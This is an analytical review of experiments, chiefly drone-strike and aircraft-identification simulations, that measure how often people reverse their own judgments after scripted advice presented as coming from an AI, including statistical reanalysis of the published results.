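# Experiments in which people reverse simulated decisions to kill on the advice of an AI

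## How an experiment can show that AI advice changed a decision

Armed forces increasingly use software that searches sensor data for possible targets and recommends a course of action, while a person keeps the authority to approve or refuse a strike. The value of that person's judgment as a safeguard depends partly on how they respond when the software disagrees with them. A few experiments have tested this with ordinary adults and officer cadets. Participants make a simulated military judgment, usually whether a target is an enemy, receive advice that the researchers present as coming from an artificial intelligence (AI), and then decide again.

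*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone warfare. Participants judged whether a site seen from the air held enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. They reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in one experiment and 67.3% in the other when the robot disagreed, but in only 1.2% and 2.2% when it agreed.

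The robot could not process images, and a script determined when it would disagree. In the aircraft-identification experiments in the same group, the researchers prepared the recommendations and labeled them as coming from an "AI algorithm". The results therefore measure how people respond to advice, not how good any real targeting system is.

### First answer, advice, final answer

The drone simulations use an advice-and-revision design, as does the aircraft task that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participant looks at something hard to make out and commits to an answer. A decision aid (a robot, an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst) then gives an opinion, and the participant answers the same question again. Researchers compare the two answers in each round and count the changes. The drone task has twelve rounds and the aircraft task has ten.

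Recording participants' first answers lets researchers compare their decisions before and after the advice. If participants answered only once, after the advice, a match between answer and advice would prove little, because many of them would have given that answer anyway.

The advice also has to be independent of the participant's judgment. An aid that really examined the pictures would tend to disagree where people had made mistakes, often on pictures they were already unsure about, so a change of mind might come more from the doubt than from the advice. Holbrook and colleagues avoided this problem by having the robot disagree in half the rounds whether or not the participant was right, and Horowitz and Kahn avoided it by randomising whether the recommendation was correct.

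People sometimes change their minds without any advice, so the researchers also need a baseline. In the drone task, the rounds in which the robot agreed provide one, but it is imperfect because agreement is also advice and probably makes people more likely to keep their first answer. Participants who answered twice with nothing in between would provide a better baseline. The aircraft task does include rounds without advice, but in those rounds participants learned that their team could not reach them and had no chance to revise their answer. Still, the gap between 1 or 2% when the robot agreed and roughly 60% when it disagreed is so large that spontaneous changes of mind probably explain little of it.

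It is harder to establish whether it mattered that the advice came from an AI. Uncertain people also defer to other people, and Holbrook and colleagues grant that this general tendency is uncontroversial. Their simulations had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether a person giving the same random opinions would have swayed participants as much. The aircraft task allows a comparison between human and AI advice, because some participants received the same kind of recommendation from a "human analyst".

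### Four ways a disagreement can end

Suppose a friendly aircraft appears on the screen for seven seconds. The participant answers "friendly" or "enemy", and the aid then gives the opposite answer. The round can end in four ways. The names in the last column come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which repeated the aircraft task with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point.

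| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (right) | Enemy (wrong) | Enemy | Follows wrong advice: automation bias |
| Friendly (right) | Enemy (wrong) | Friendly | Rejects wrong advice: correct reject |
| Enemy (wrong) | Friendly (right) | Friendly | Follows correct advice: correct use |
| Enemy (wrong) | Friendly (right) | Enemy | Rejects correct advice: algorithm aversion |

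When there are only two possible answers and the AI disagrees with the participant, exactly one of the two is right. A participant who identified the aircraft correctly can only err by switching to the AI's wrong answer (automation bias), and one who misidentified it can only err by rejecting the AI's correct answer (algorithm aversion). Skilled observers will be wrongly contradicted more often than poor ones because more of their first answers are right, so a raw count of errors can mislead. A fairer measure divides the number of errors by the number of rounds in which the participant could have made them.

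The table leaves out rounds in which the AI agrees with the participant's first answer. If the AI confirms a mistaken answer, the participant usually keeps it, perhaps with more confidence, and comparing the first and final answers shows no effect of the advice.

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants, which in these experiments means following its wrong advice. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996 for a mental shortcut, the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) uses their definition in work for the US Army Research Laboratory. The coding in the table is broader because it also counts a participant who carefully considers the wrong advice and then follows it.

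Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm. The advice-and-revision design can detect only commission errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that their participants could never correct an answer without first receiving advice.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice when it should be followed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it. The experiments provide weaker evidence, because a participant who keeps a wrong answer may distrust the algorithm or may just feel sure of what he or she saw. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot fully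 separate the two.

Holbrook and colleagues call what they observed overtrust, which means trusting a machine beyond its actual competence. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, place it on a scale of calibration, where trust can match, fall short of or exceed what a technology can do. However, trust is an attitude, while a change of answer is behaviour. Ullrich and colleagues treat a person's decision to use a system as a proxy for trust, but concede that habit and other influences can produce the same behaviour. Overtrust is also defined relative to the machine's real competence, whether or not the person could have known it.

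### Why 60% and 30% can describe the same behaviour

The drone and aircraft experiments use different measures for their main results. Holbrook and colleagues give a reversal rate, the share of disagreement trials (rounds in which the aid contradicts the participant's first answer) in which the participant changes that answer. Kahn and colleagues give a switching rate, the share of all advised rounds in which the participant changes the answer, whether the advice agreed or disagreed with it.

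If a participant receives advice in ten rounds, the aid might disagree in five of them, and the participant might change the answer in three of those five and in none of the others. The reversal rate is then 60%, or three of the five disagreements, and the switching rate is 30%, or three of the ten advised rounds.

In general, let *d* be the share of advised rounds with a disagreement, *r* the reversal rate, and *a* the rate at which people change their answer after agreement. Then

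switching rate = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *a*.

The robot in the drone simulations disagreed half the time, so *d* is 0.5. Reversal rates of 58.3% and 67.3% therefore convert to switching rates of about 30% and 35%. Comparing the drone study's 58.3% directly with a switching rate from the aircraft study would make the drone participants look about twice as deferential as they were when measured by switching rate.

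The switching rate has a further weakness: it depends on how good the aid is. If a participant is right with probability *p* and the aid, independently, with probability *q*, they disagree with probability

*d* = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

An aid that is right half the time disagrees with participants half the time, however skilled they are. If a participant is right in 80% of rounds and the aid in 90%, they disagree in only 26%. A person who gives way in 60% of disagreements, and never changes an answer after agreement, would have a switching rate of 30% with the first aid and about 16% with the second. Switching rates are therefore safe to compare only between experiments in which the aid disagrees with people about equally often.

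### Experiments before 2020

Psychologists had studied deference to machines since the 1990s, at first with aviation in mind. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid, which monitored the system and recommended actions, to students who did it without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the detailed counts. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events,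 against 83.68 for the others.

In a military task run by Dzindolet and colleagues, students saw some 200 slides of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When they saw an automated aid's verdict before answering, their error rate was 0.27 if the aid was wrong and 0.13 if it was right. In companion studies, the students answered before seeing the verdict. At the end they chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's, and 81% of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that committing to an answer first removes automation bias. The drone results seem to conflict with that conclusion, since those participants also committed first and still changed their answers. But choosing whose answers will determine a reward is a different decision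 from revising one doubtful answer.

Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would obey a robot in a staged emergency. As Ullrich and colleagues recount it, participants first watched a demonstration in which the robot guide failed half the time. Then smoke appeared and a fire alarm sounded. Participants followed the robot even when they had seen it fail, and even when they noticed it was heading the wrong way. In the team's earlier virtual simulations, people had not followed a faulty robot.

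None of these experiments recorded a first answer and then let participants revise it after seeing the advice. The later experiments did, and their decisions were about killing. Before the task began, Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The samples also grew, from 80 students in Skitka's flight task to 135 undergraduates and 423 adults recruited online in the United States for the drone simulations. Horowitz and Kahn used the method with 9,000 respondents in countries as different as Sweden, Japan and Russia, and the 236 West Point cadets were training to become army officers.

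## The drone simulation: how often people reversed, and what made them more likely to

Holbrook and colleagues ran the drone simulation twice, first in a laboratory with students at the University of California, Merced, and then online with adults in the United States. They wanted to know how readily people adopt a machine's advice when they cannot check its accuracy, and which qualities of the machine make them more likely to adopt it. The military story was meant to make the decisions feel grave, not to copy how real drone crews identify targets.

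### One trial, from the photographs to the missile

In the simulation, an armed drone flies itself to twelve destinations, and the participant decides at each one whether to fire. Eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings appear one after another, for 650 milliseconds each, with no pause in between. Four are overlaid with a check mark, which means enemies occupy the site, and four with a tilde (~), which means civilian allies do. One photograph then reappears without its symbol and stays on the screen for as long as the participant needs. It always comes from the third to the sixth place in the series, avoiding the beginning and end, which people tend to remember best.

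The participant has to remember which symbol the photograph had, because the buildings give no clue to who is inside. The task requires no skill in reading aerial images. In *Study* (2024), UC Merced's news summary, Holbrook called the challenge "doable but hard". Pilot tests helped the researchers make it hard enough that people would need the robot, but easy enough that they would have grounds to resist it.

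The participant answers "enemy" or "ally" and gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The robot then gives its view, for example "I don't agree. I think this image had an ally symbol." It agrees in six trials and disagrees in six, in a fixed order, regardless of the participant's answers. The computer shuffles the photographs, so the disagreements are unrelated to the correct answers. The participant identifies the site again and gives a second confidence rating. The robot thanks participants who have come round to its view and repeats its objection to those who have not. The participant then either withdraws or fires a missile, which sets off an animation of the site exploding. The next trial begins without feedback on whether the decision was right, so participants have no chance to discover that the advice is random.

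Before the first trial, the researchers tried to make participants feel that innocent lives depended on them. They showed the pictures of civilians and strike damage, and explained that the enemies were violent, members of ISIS for example. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing. In interviews and questionnaires afterwards, participants reported that they had taken the task seriously. This is weaker evidence for the online experiment, because the researchers excluded anyone who did not report taking it seriously.

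The robot introduced itself as a partner, warned that it could make mistakes, and said that the final decisions belonged to the participant. Several cues suggested that it was competent. It said it was programmed to process images like the ones in the task, it agreed with the participant in a practice trial, and in the laboratory it turned toward the pictures as if watching them. It also claimed to run on separate software from the program that displayed the photographs, presumably so that participants wouldn't suspect it already knew the answers.

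### How often participants reversed

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| Mean age | 21 | 42 |
| Share of women | 78.5% | 42.8% |
| Robot | Humanoid, in the room or on a screen | Three virtual robots, more or less humanlike |
| Mean confidence in first identification (0–100) | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| First identifications that were right, all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
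| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed after agreement | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Force decisions reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were right, disagreement trials only | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Experiment 2 replicated the main result of Experiment 1 with people who were twice as old on average and from more varied backgrounds. The reversal rate was nine percentage points higher, but the setting, participants and robots all differed, so the comparison cannot show why.

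Participants chose whether to fire only once per trial, at the end, so they had no earlier force decision to reverse. Holbrook and colleagues instead counted a reversal when participants withdrew from a site they had first identified as enemy, or fired on one they had first identified as civilian. This included anyone who identified a site as enemy twice and then chose not to fire. In Experiment 1, the reversal rate was almost four percentage points higher for force decisions than for identifications, so some participants must have kept their identification after the robot's first objection and then acted against it. The second objection may have persuaded them, or they may have been unwilling to fire.

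The drop in accuracy to 53.8% and 41.3% covers only the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, participants almost always kept their first answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. If first answers were equally accurate in both halves, final accuracy across all trials was about 63% in Experiment 1 and 53% in Experiment 2. UC Merced reported that accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final ones. The 50% figure is close for Experiment 2, which was online, but too low for Experiment 1, which took place in a laboratory. Participants reversed their choices in about two-thirds of disagreements. The university described this as about two-thirds of people letting the robot change their minds, but the same person could reverse in some trials and not in others.

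The 41.3% is hard to reconcile with the other results. Holbrook and colleagues report that in both experiments participants reversed wrong first answers more often than right ones, so that being right at first gave some protection against the random advice. The numbers from Experiment 1 fit this. Suppose participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. They would then have kept 41.7% of their right answers and corrected 58.3% of their wrong ones, which gives a final accuracy of

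0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.46.

The actual figure, 53.8%, is higher, as we would expect if people reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones. The same calculation for Experiment 2 gives 45%, but the published figure is lower. Taken at face value, this means participants reversed right answers more often than wrong ones. First answers could have been unusually accurate in the disagreement trials, but more than 75% of them would have had to be right, compared with 65% overall. Chance is unlikely to have produced such a gap, since the pictures were random and there were some 2,500 disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues have made their data public, so others could check the published figure. The reversal rates do not depend on it.

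Holbrook and colleagues were struck by how often people reversed their decisions, given that the simulated stakes were innocent lives and the robot had said it could be wrong. They point out that participants could have decided that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty, and ignored it. But a participant who felt close to guessing had little reason to think so, because even a perfect robot would disagree with a guesser half the time.

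The drone simulations had no human adviser to compare with the robot, but an experiment on a harmless task compared AI and human advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face appeared with advice, which was right exactly half the time. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from humans. On average, participants' answers matched the AI advice on 48.4 faces and the human advice on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A human partner in the drone task might therefore have been about as persuasive as the robot, although participants in the face task didn't talk with a partner and no lives were at stake.

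The advice about faces had much less influence than the robot did. In either task, people who ignored the advice would still have matched it about half the time. Pearson and colleagues' participants matched it in about 60% of cases, whereas drone participants' final identifications matched the robot's view in about 79% of trials in Experiment 1 and 83% in Experiment 2. Difficulty probably does not explain the gap, because in earlier research people without advice judged these faces correctly about 71% of the time, close to the accuracy of first answers in the drone task. A more likely reason is that participants could look at the face while they considered the advice, whereas in the drone task they had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and the robot repeated its objection if they kept their answer.

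### A robot in the room or on a screen

In Experiment 1, 66 students sat two metres from RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall. Its torso, arms and fingers moved, and a projector inside its head could animate its face. The other 69 students saw an animated version of the robot on a screen, at the same height and about the same distance. Both versions spoke the same lines and made the same gestures.

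Holbrook and colleagues expected the physical robot to be more persuasive. They cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a robot suggested odd actions, such as throwing books in the trash. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on a screen.

The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to reversals of identifications or force decisions, although students rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale) and slightly more alive. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that both versions were so humanlike that this masked any effect of a physical body. The experiment may also have been too small to detect one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of physical presence on how strongly disagreement prompted reversals includes both a tripling of the odds and a cut of three-quarters,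 so the result is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

### Human likeness

Experiment 2 tested whether the robot had been so persuasive because it resembled a person. Participants worked with one of three virtual robots. The first was the animated humanoid from Experiment 1. The second was a motionless machine with cameras, which spoke with the same voice and reacted to participants' choices in the same words. The third looked the same as the second, but during the trials it gave its verdict only in a text box and did not react to anything participants did.

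| Robot | Participants | Rated human likeness (1–5) | Rated intelligence (1–5) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 146 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 67.9% |
| Machine that spoke | 139 | 2.54 | 4.17 | 68.9% |
| Machine that used a text box | 138 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 65.1% |

Participants followed the speaking machine's advice about as often as the humanoid's, so a human shape did not increase reversals, though speech may have increased them slightly. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction modestly increases trust, largely regardless of appearance, and argue that even a small increase matters when lives depend on many such decisions.

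The evidence for this modest effect is weak. Each participant had six disagreement trials, so each reversal rate is based on between 828 and 876 decisions. With samples that size, chance alone could produce a gap of about four and a half points, and the gaps here are 2.8 and 3.8 points. Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model did find significant differences, but in how much disagreement raised the odds of a reversal compared with agreement. On an odds scale, a change from 1% to 2% counts as much as a change from 50% to 67%, so the few reversals that followed agreement could have strongly affected the result.

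The three robots also differed less than the researchers intended. Participants rated the text-box machine almost as humanlike as the humanoid. This may be partly because it had already talked to them. The researchers kept the spoken introduction in all three conditions so that everyone would understand the task equally well. Nobody received advice from software without a voice or a body, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would have reversed their decisions with a plain label on a screen.

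Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be small because people consider whether a machine looks suited to its job. A box with cameras looks well equipped to classify pictures, while a face and an expressive voice might matter more for negotiating or judging a stranger's intentions.

Other researchers have found no benefit from human likeness, or have found that people follow humanlike AIs less. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own, much as in the drone task. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers. In another, on moral judgments, people liked a humanlike voice better but followed a robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni thinks that people regard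 machines as more objective than humans. If so, seeming human would make people less inclined to follow a machine's advice. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an air traffic control simulation in which a more humanlike agent had no significant effect on trust.

Holbrook's other work points in the opposite direction. His group has built virtual-reality simulations of emergencies that would be too difficult to stage physically. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a robot guides a person to an exit. The system in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) also measures behaviour such as the distance people keep from the robot. In *How I AI*, a UC Merced profile of his laboratory,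 Holbrook reports that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, and that in one study more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. He gives no sample sizes there, so these results are difficult to weigh against the small differences in the drone experiment. The difference in tasks might also matter, because a robot that leads someone through a burning building uses its body to do the job, while the drone robot only had to give an opinion about a picture.

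### How intelligent the robot seemed

Holbrook and colleagues attach more importance to how intelligent participants thought the robot was. After the last trial, participants rated its intelligence on five-point scales from a standard robotics questionnaire, between opposites such as "incompetent" and "competent". The average ratings were close to 4 for every version of the robot. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants who gave higher ratings reversed more often in both experiments, and that their confidence rose more when the robot agreed with them.

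In Experiment 2, participants also rated how well they and the robot could each do this task. They gave the robot an average of 3.78, not far below "good", and themselves 2.85, just under "fair". The further participants rated the robot above themselves, the more likely they were to reverse. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people changed their answers at least partly because they believed the robot was competent, and not just to be polite or to obey. The results for the text-box machine give this some support, because participants still reversed in 65.1% of disagreements even though it did not thank or contradict anyone aloud during the trials.

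But participants rated the robot after the task, so it is hard to separate cause and effect. Someone who had deferred to the robot five times might call it intelligent because that made those choices look sensible. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each participant is told about the aid's quality before the task, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their aircraft experiment.

When Holbrook and colleagues analysed the disagreement trials alone, the coefficients linking intelligence ratings to reversed identifications were negative (−0.55 in Experiment 1 and −0.63 in Experiment 2). They report coding a reversal as 1 and a repeated answer as 0, so people who thought the robot more intelligent would have reversed less often. This contradicts the paper's text, which does not explain the discrepancy. The software may have predicted repeated answers instead of reversals in these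 models, since the results for confidence and for the robot's skill at the task fit the authors' interpretation. Still, the link between perceived intelligence and reversals is less certain than the reversal rates.

### How sure participants were

Participants tended to reverse answers they had doubted from the start. In Experiment 1, their average confidence in the first answer was 66.0 when they kept it after the robot disagreed and 48.9 when they reversed it. In Experiment 2, the averages were 67.0 and 50.0. Participants were also less confident in first answers that were wrong, which helps explain why they would reverse those more readily.

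The robot's reply changed how confident participants were in their answers. When it agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments. The robot agreed at random, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right, and it raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. When the robot disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by 9.5 points in Experiment 1 and 8.4 in Experiment 2.

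Participants who switched to the robot's answer were generally still unsure when they went on to decide about the missile. In Experiment 1, their average confidence in the new answer was 48.4, almost exactly what it had been in the old one. In Experiment 2, confidence rose by four points after the switch, to 54.0.

These are correlations, because the researchers did not control how confident each participant felt. People who are generally unsure of themselves might also be generally deferential. An Australian experiment came closer to a direct test by making the evidence harder to see. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had officer cadets watch video clips of about 20 seconds and click to shoot anyone who posed a threat. Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated the output of an AI system, some of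 them false. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of 54 cadets who watched clear clips. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The labels still made no significant difference.

The cadets who watched the blurred clips decided correctly 69.4% of the time, similar to the accuracy of first answers in the drone simulation. But they felt much surer, and most remained confident even when they were wrong. This suggests that people's willingness to follow advice depends more on how certain they feel than on how accurate they are. The cadets could also compare the labels with what they saw, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. Drone participants had no way to catch the robot's errors. The comparison is limited because 27 people are too few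 to rule out a moderate effect, and because the cadets saw the labels before committing to an answer.

### Whether the first answer was "ally" or "enemy"

In both experiments, participants were less likely to reverse if they had first answered "ally" than if they had answered "enemy", so the robot could talk them out of a strike more easily than into one. Holbrook and colleagues see this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. They suggest that people making real decisions might likewise resist bad advice to cause harm more than bad advice to refrain from it.

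Part of the difference may be unrelated to killing. In the second identification, people only said which symbol was on the photograph, and their answer harmed nobody. Enemy sites had the check mark and allied sites had the tilde, so the same pattern would appear if people remembered one symbol better than the other, or were less sure of their "enemy" answers for some other reason.

The force decisions provide better evidence of reluctance. A first answer of "enemy" multiplied the odds of a reversed identification by about 1.6 in both experiments, but it multiplied the odds of a reversed force decision by 2.1 in Experiment 1 and 2.3 in Experiment 2. Something else also made participants reluctant to fire, and memory for the symbols does not easily explain it.

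It is less clear that this caution was meant to save lives. The researchers told participants that sparing enemies would also cost civilian lives, so in the scenario withdrawing could be as deadly as a mistaken strike. Participants who preferred to withdraw may have felt more responsible for deaths they caused than for deaths they failed to prevent. They may also have just disliked watching a site explode.

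The estimates from the Australian experiment do not suggest the same reluctance, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues concluded that their cadets hesitated to shoot. For one series of clear clips, they estimated that cadets would decide correctly 94% of the time when a uniformed person with a false label held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the same person held an unusually shaped camera. Cadets would therefore shoot in about two-thirds of the camera cases. Uncertainty about an object that might have been a weapon apparently made them more willing to fire.

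Even in the drone simulation, reluctance to kill provided limited protection. When participants first identified a site as civilian ("ally") and the robot disagreed, they went on to fire in a little over half of those trials in both experiments. This is a rough estimate based on the published odds, and it assumes that participants gave "ally" and "enemy" as first answers equally often.

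## When changing one's mind on AI advice is a mistake

Holbrook and colleagues call what they observed overtrust, and the random advice did make participants less accurate. If first answers in Experiment 1 were as accurate in the disagreement trials as they were overall, then out of every 100 disagreements, participants gave up a right answer roughly 38 times and corrected a wrong one roughly 20 times. They kept a right answer about 34 times and a wrong one about 8 times, so their accuracy in these trials fell by about 18 percentage points.

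Participants did not know that the advice was random, so changing their minds could have been sensible even when it turned out badly. Whether they trusted the robot too much depends on how accurate they had reason to think it was, compared with themselves.

### When switching pays

Let *p* be the probability that a person's first answer is right, and *q* the probability that the aid is right. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and that the person and the aid make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The aid is right and the person wrong with probability *q*(1 − *p*), and the opposite happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Once they have disagreed, the aid is therefore right with probability

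*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

This is more than one half only if *q* is greater than *p*. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should switch if the aid is more accurate than they are, and otherwise keep their first answer.

In Experiment 1, *p* was about 0.72. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, its chance of being right after a disagreement would have been 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.072), or about 78%. The real robot was right half the time, which gives 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.36), or 28%. The table shows how this chance varies with the person's accuracy and the aid's.

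| Chance that the first answer is right | Aid right 50% of the time | Aid right 72% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 72% | 90% |
| 65% | 35% | 58% | 83% |
| 72% | 28% | 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 10% | 22% | 50% |

These percentages assume that the person and the aid make mistakes independently, but the rule holds without that assumption. If both are right in a share *s* of rounds, the aid alone is right in a share *q* − *s* and the person alone in a share *p* − *s*, so the aid is right in most disagreements whenever *q* is greater than *p*.

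The relevant *p* is the person's chance of being right in that particular round, which varies. A participant who has completely forgotten the symbol is guessing, and loses no accuracy on average by following even a random robot. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, where every level of reliance does equally badly if neither the human nor the AI knows anything. In the drone task, participants lost accuracy in the rounds where they remembered something about the symbol but followed the robot instead.

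Innocent lives were at stake in the simulations, and either kind of mistake could be deadly, so the high stakes alone were not a reason to keep a first answer. They were a good reason to look for more evidence, but participants had nowhere to find it.

Stakes matter more for the decision to fire, because many people would consider a mistaken strike worse than a mistaken withdrawal. If a mistaken strike is *k* times as bad, a person should fire only if the probability that the site holds enemies is above *k*/(*k* + 1). Suppose a participant with *p* = 0.72 answers "ally" and a robot that is right 90% of the time answers "enemy". The probability of enemies is then 78%. A participant who thinks a mistaken strike is twice as bad has a threshold of 67% and should fire, but one who thinks it is four times as bad has a threshold of 80% and should withdraw. Both should still change their identification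 to "enemy".

### What participants could know about the robot

The rule for identifications only requires a person to judge whether the AI is more accurate than they are. In Experiment 2, participants on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, but they gave these ratings only after the last trial. If they already believed this during the task, it made sense for them to switch. Someone who thought the robot was better in every round should have switched whenever it disagreed, whereas participants switched in about two-thirds of disagreements. The answers they kept were mostly ones they felt surer of, which also fits the rule.

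Participants may also have underrated themselves, since they got 65% of their first answers right in a task that was meant to be hard. Guo and colleagues note that people can misjudge whether to follow an AI because they are wrong about its accuracy or their own. Someone who overestimates *q* or underestimates *p* will switch too often, but "overtrust" is a good name only for overestimating *q*.

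It is harder to decide whether they had good grounds for rating the robot so highly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists the kinds of information a person can use to compare an AI's likely accuracy with their own. One is past performance. Another is the case itself, as when a photographer overrides automatic exposure in a snowy landscape because she knows it tends to fail there. The recommendation can also help, if the person knows the AI rarely makes mistakes in one direction. An AI can also give an explanation that makes its answer easy to check, such as a highlighted path through a maze.

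Drone participants had very little information for judging the robot's advice. They had no record of whether its past answers were right, and no reason to think it was better at some photographs than others or more reliable when it said "enemy". The robot gave no explanation they could check, and the symbol no longer appeared on the photograph.

Feedback on outcomes would have helped the drone participants most. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) compared people who learned the outcomes of their decisions with people who did not. Feedback tended to raise trust over time but lowered it after a bad experience with the AI. People without feedback couldn't know whether following the advice was helping or hurting them. The drone participants got no feedback either, so bad advice never lowered their trust in the robot.

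That left participants with the robot's description of itself as programmed for the task but fallible. Critics of the participants can fairly say the robot had not shown any competence, since its agreement in a single practice trial proved little. A careful person might want to see a machine succeed a few times before trusting it over her own memory in a life-and-death decision.

The admission of fallibility is weak evidence, because even an excellent aid can make mistakes. The lack of any demonstrated competence is a better objection, but not a decisive one. People who are unsure of the robot's accuracy, *q*, can decide using its average over the possibilities they consider. Someone who thought the robot was equally likely to be 90% accurate or guessing should treat it as 70% accurate, just below the 72% for first answers in Experiment 1. Someone who thought every accuracy from 50% to 100%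 was equally likely should treat it as 75% accurate, just above that figure. Both assumptions seem reasonable for someone who knows almost nothing about the robot, but they lead to opposite choices.

Participants also had some reason to be more optimistic. The researchers had introduced the robot as a partner, and people generally expect a partner supplied by a university to be of some use. The participants were wrong because the experiment depended on misleading them about what the robot could do.

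### Whether the disagreements gave the robot away

Holbrook and colleagues think the frequent disagreements could have revealed that the robot was unreliable, but they do not calculate how strong this evidence was, so the estimate that follows is not theirs.

If a participant is right 72% of the time, a robot that is right 90% of the time would agree with them in 67.6% of trials (0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.28), or about eight out of twelve. A random robot would agree in six on average, and the drone robot agreed in exactly six. The binomial probability of exactly six agreements is 0.226 if the robot is random and 0.102 if it is 90% accurate, so this result is only about 2.2 times as likely from a random robot as from one that is 90% accurate.

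Evidence of this strength should change the mind of someone who was undecided about the robot, but not of someone who started out fairly confident in it. A participant who begins 80% sure that the robot is 90% accurate, and thinks that otherwise it is guessing, should still be about 64% sure after all twelve trials. Her average estimate of its accuracy should then be 76%, so it would still make sense for her to switch. A participant who began undecided between the same two possibilities should end up with an estimate of about 62% and keep his first answers.

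Participants could learn even less from counting than the figure of 2.2 suggests. They had the full count only at the end, and three agreements in six trials give a ratio of 1.5. The robot also agreed in the practice trial, which counted slightly in its favour, and including that trial lowers the final ratio from 2.2 to 1.6. In Experiment 2, the ratio is only 1.4 before the practice trial is included, because first answers were right 65% of the time and less accurate people can learn less about an adviser from its disagreements.

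Counting disagreements treats them all alike, but people can do better by considering how sure they were each time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If you are certain of an answer and someone contradicts you, you can be equally certain that they are wrong, and trust them less next time. You learn much less from a disagreement when you were unsure.

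Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback, using a task similar to the drone simulation. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which contained more, and said how confident they were. One of four virtual advisers, each with a photographed face and a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and the volunteers answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71% of the time. The advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched it. Half the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung report that even volunteers without feedback could tell which advisers were better, as long as the advisers' judgments were independent of their own.

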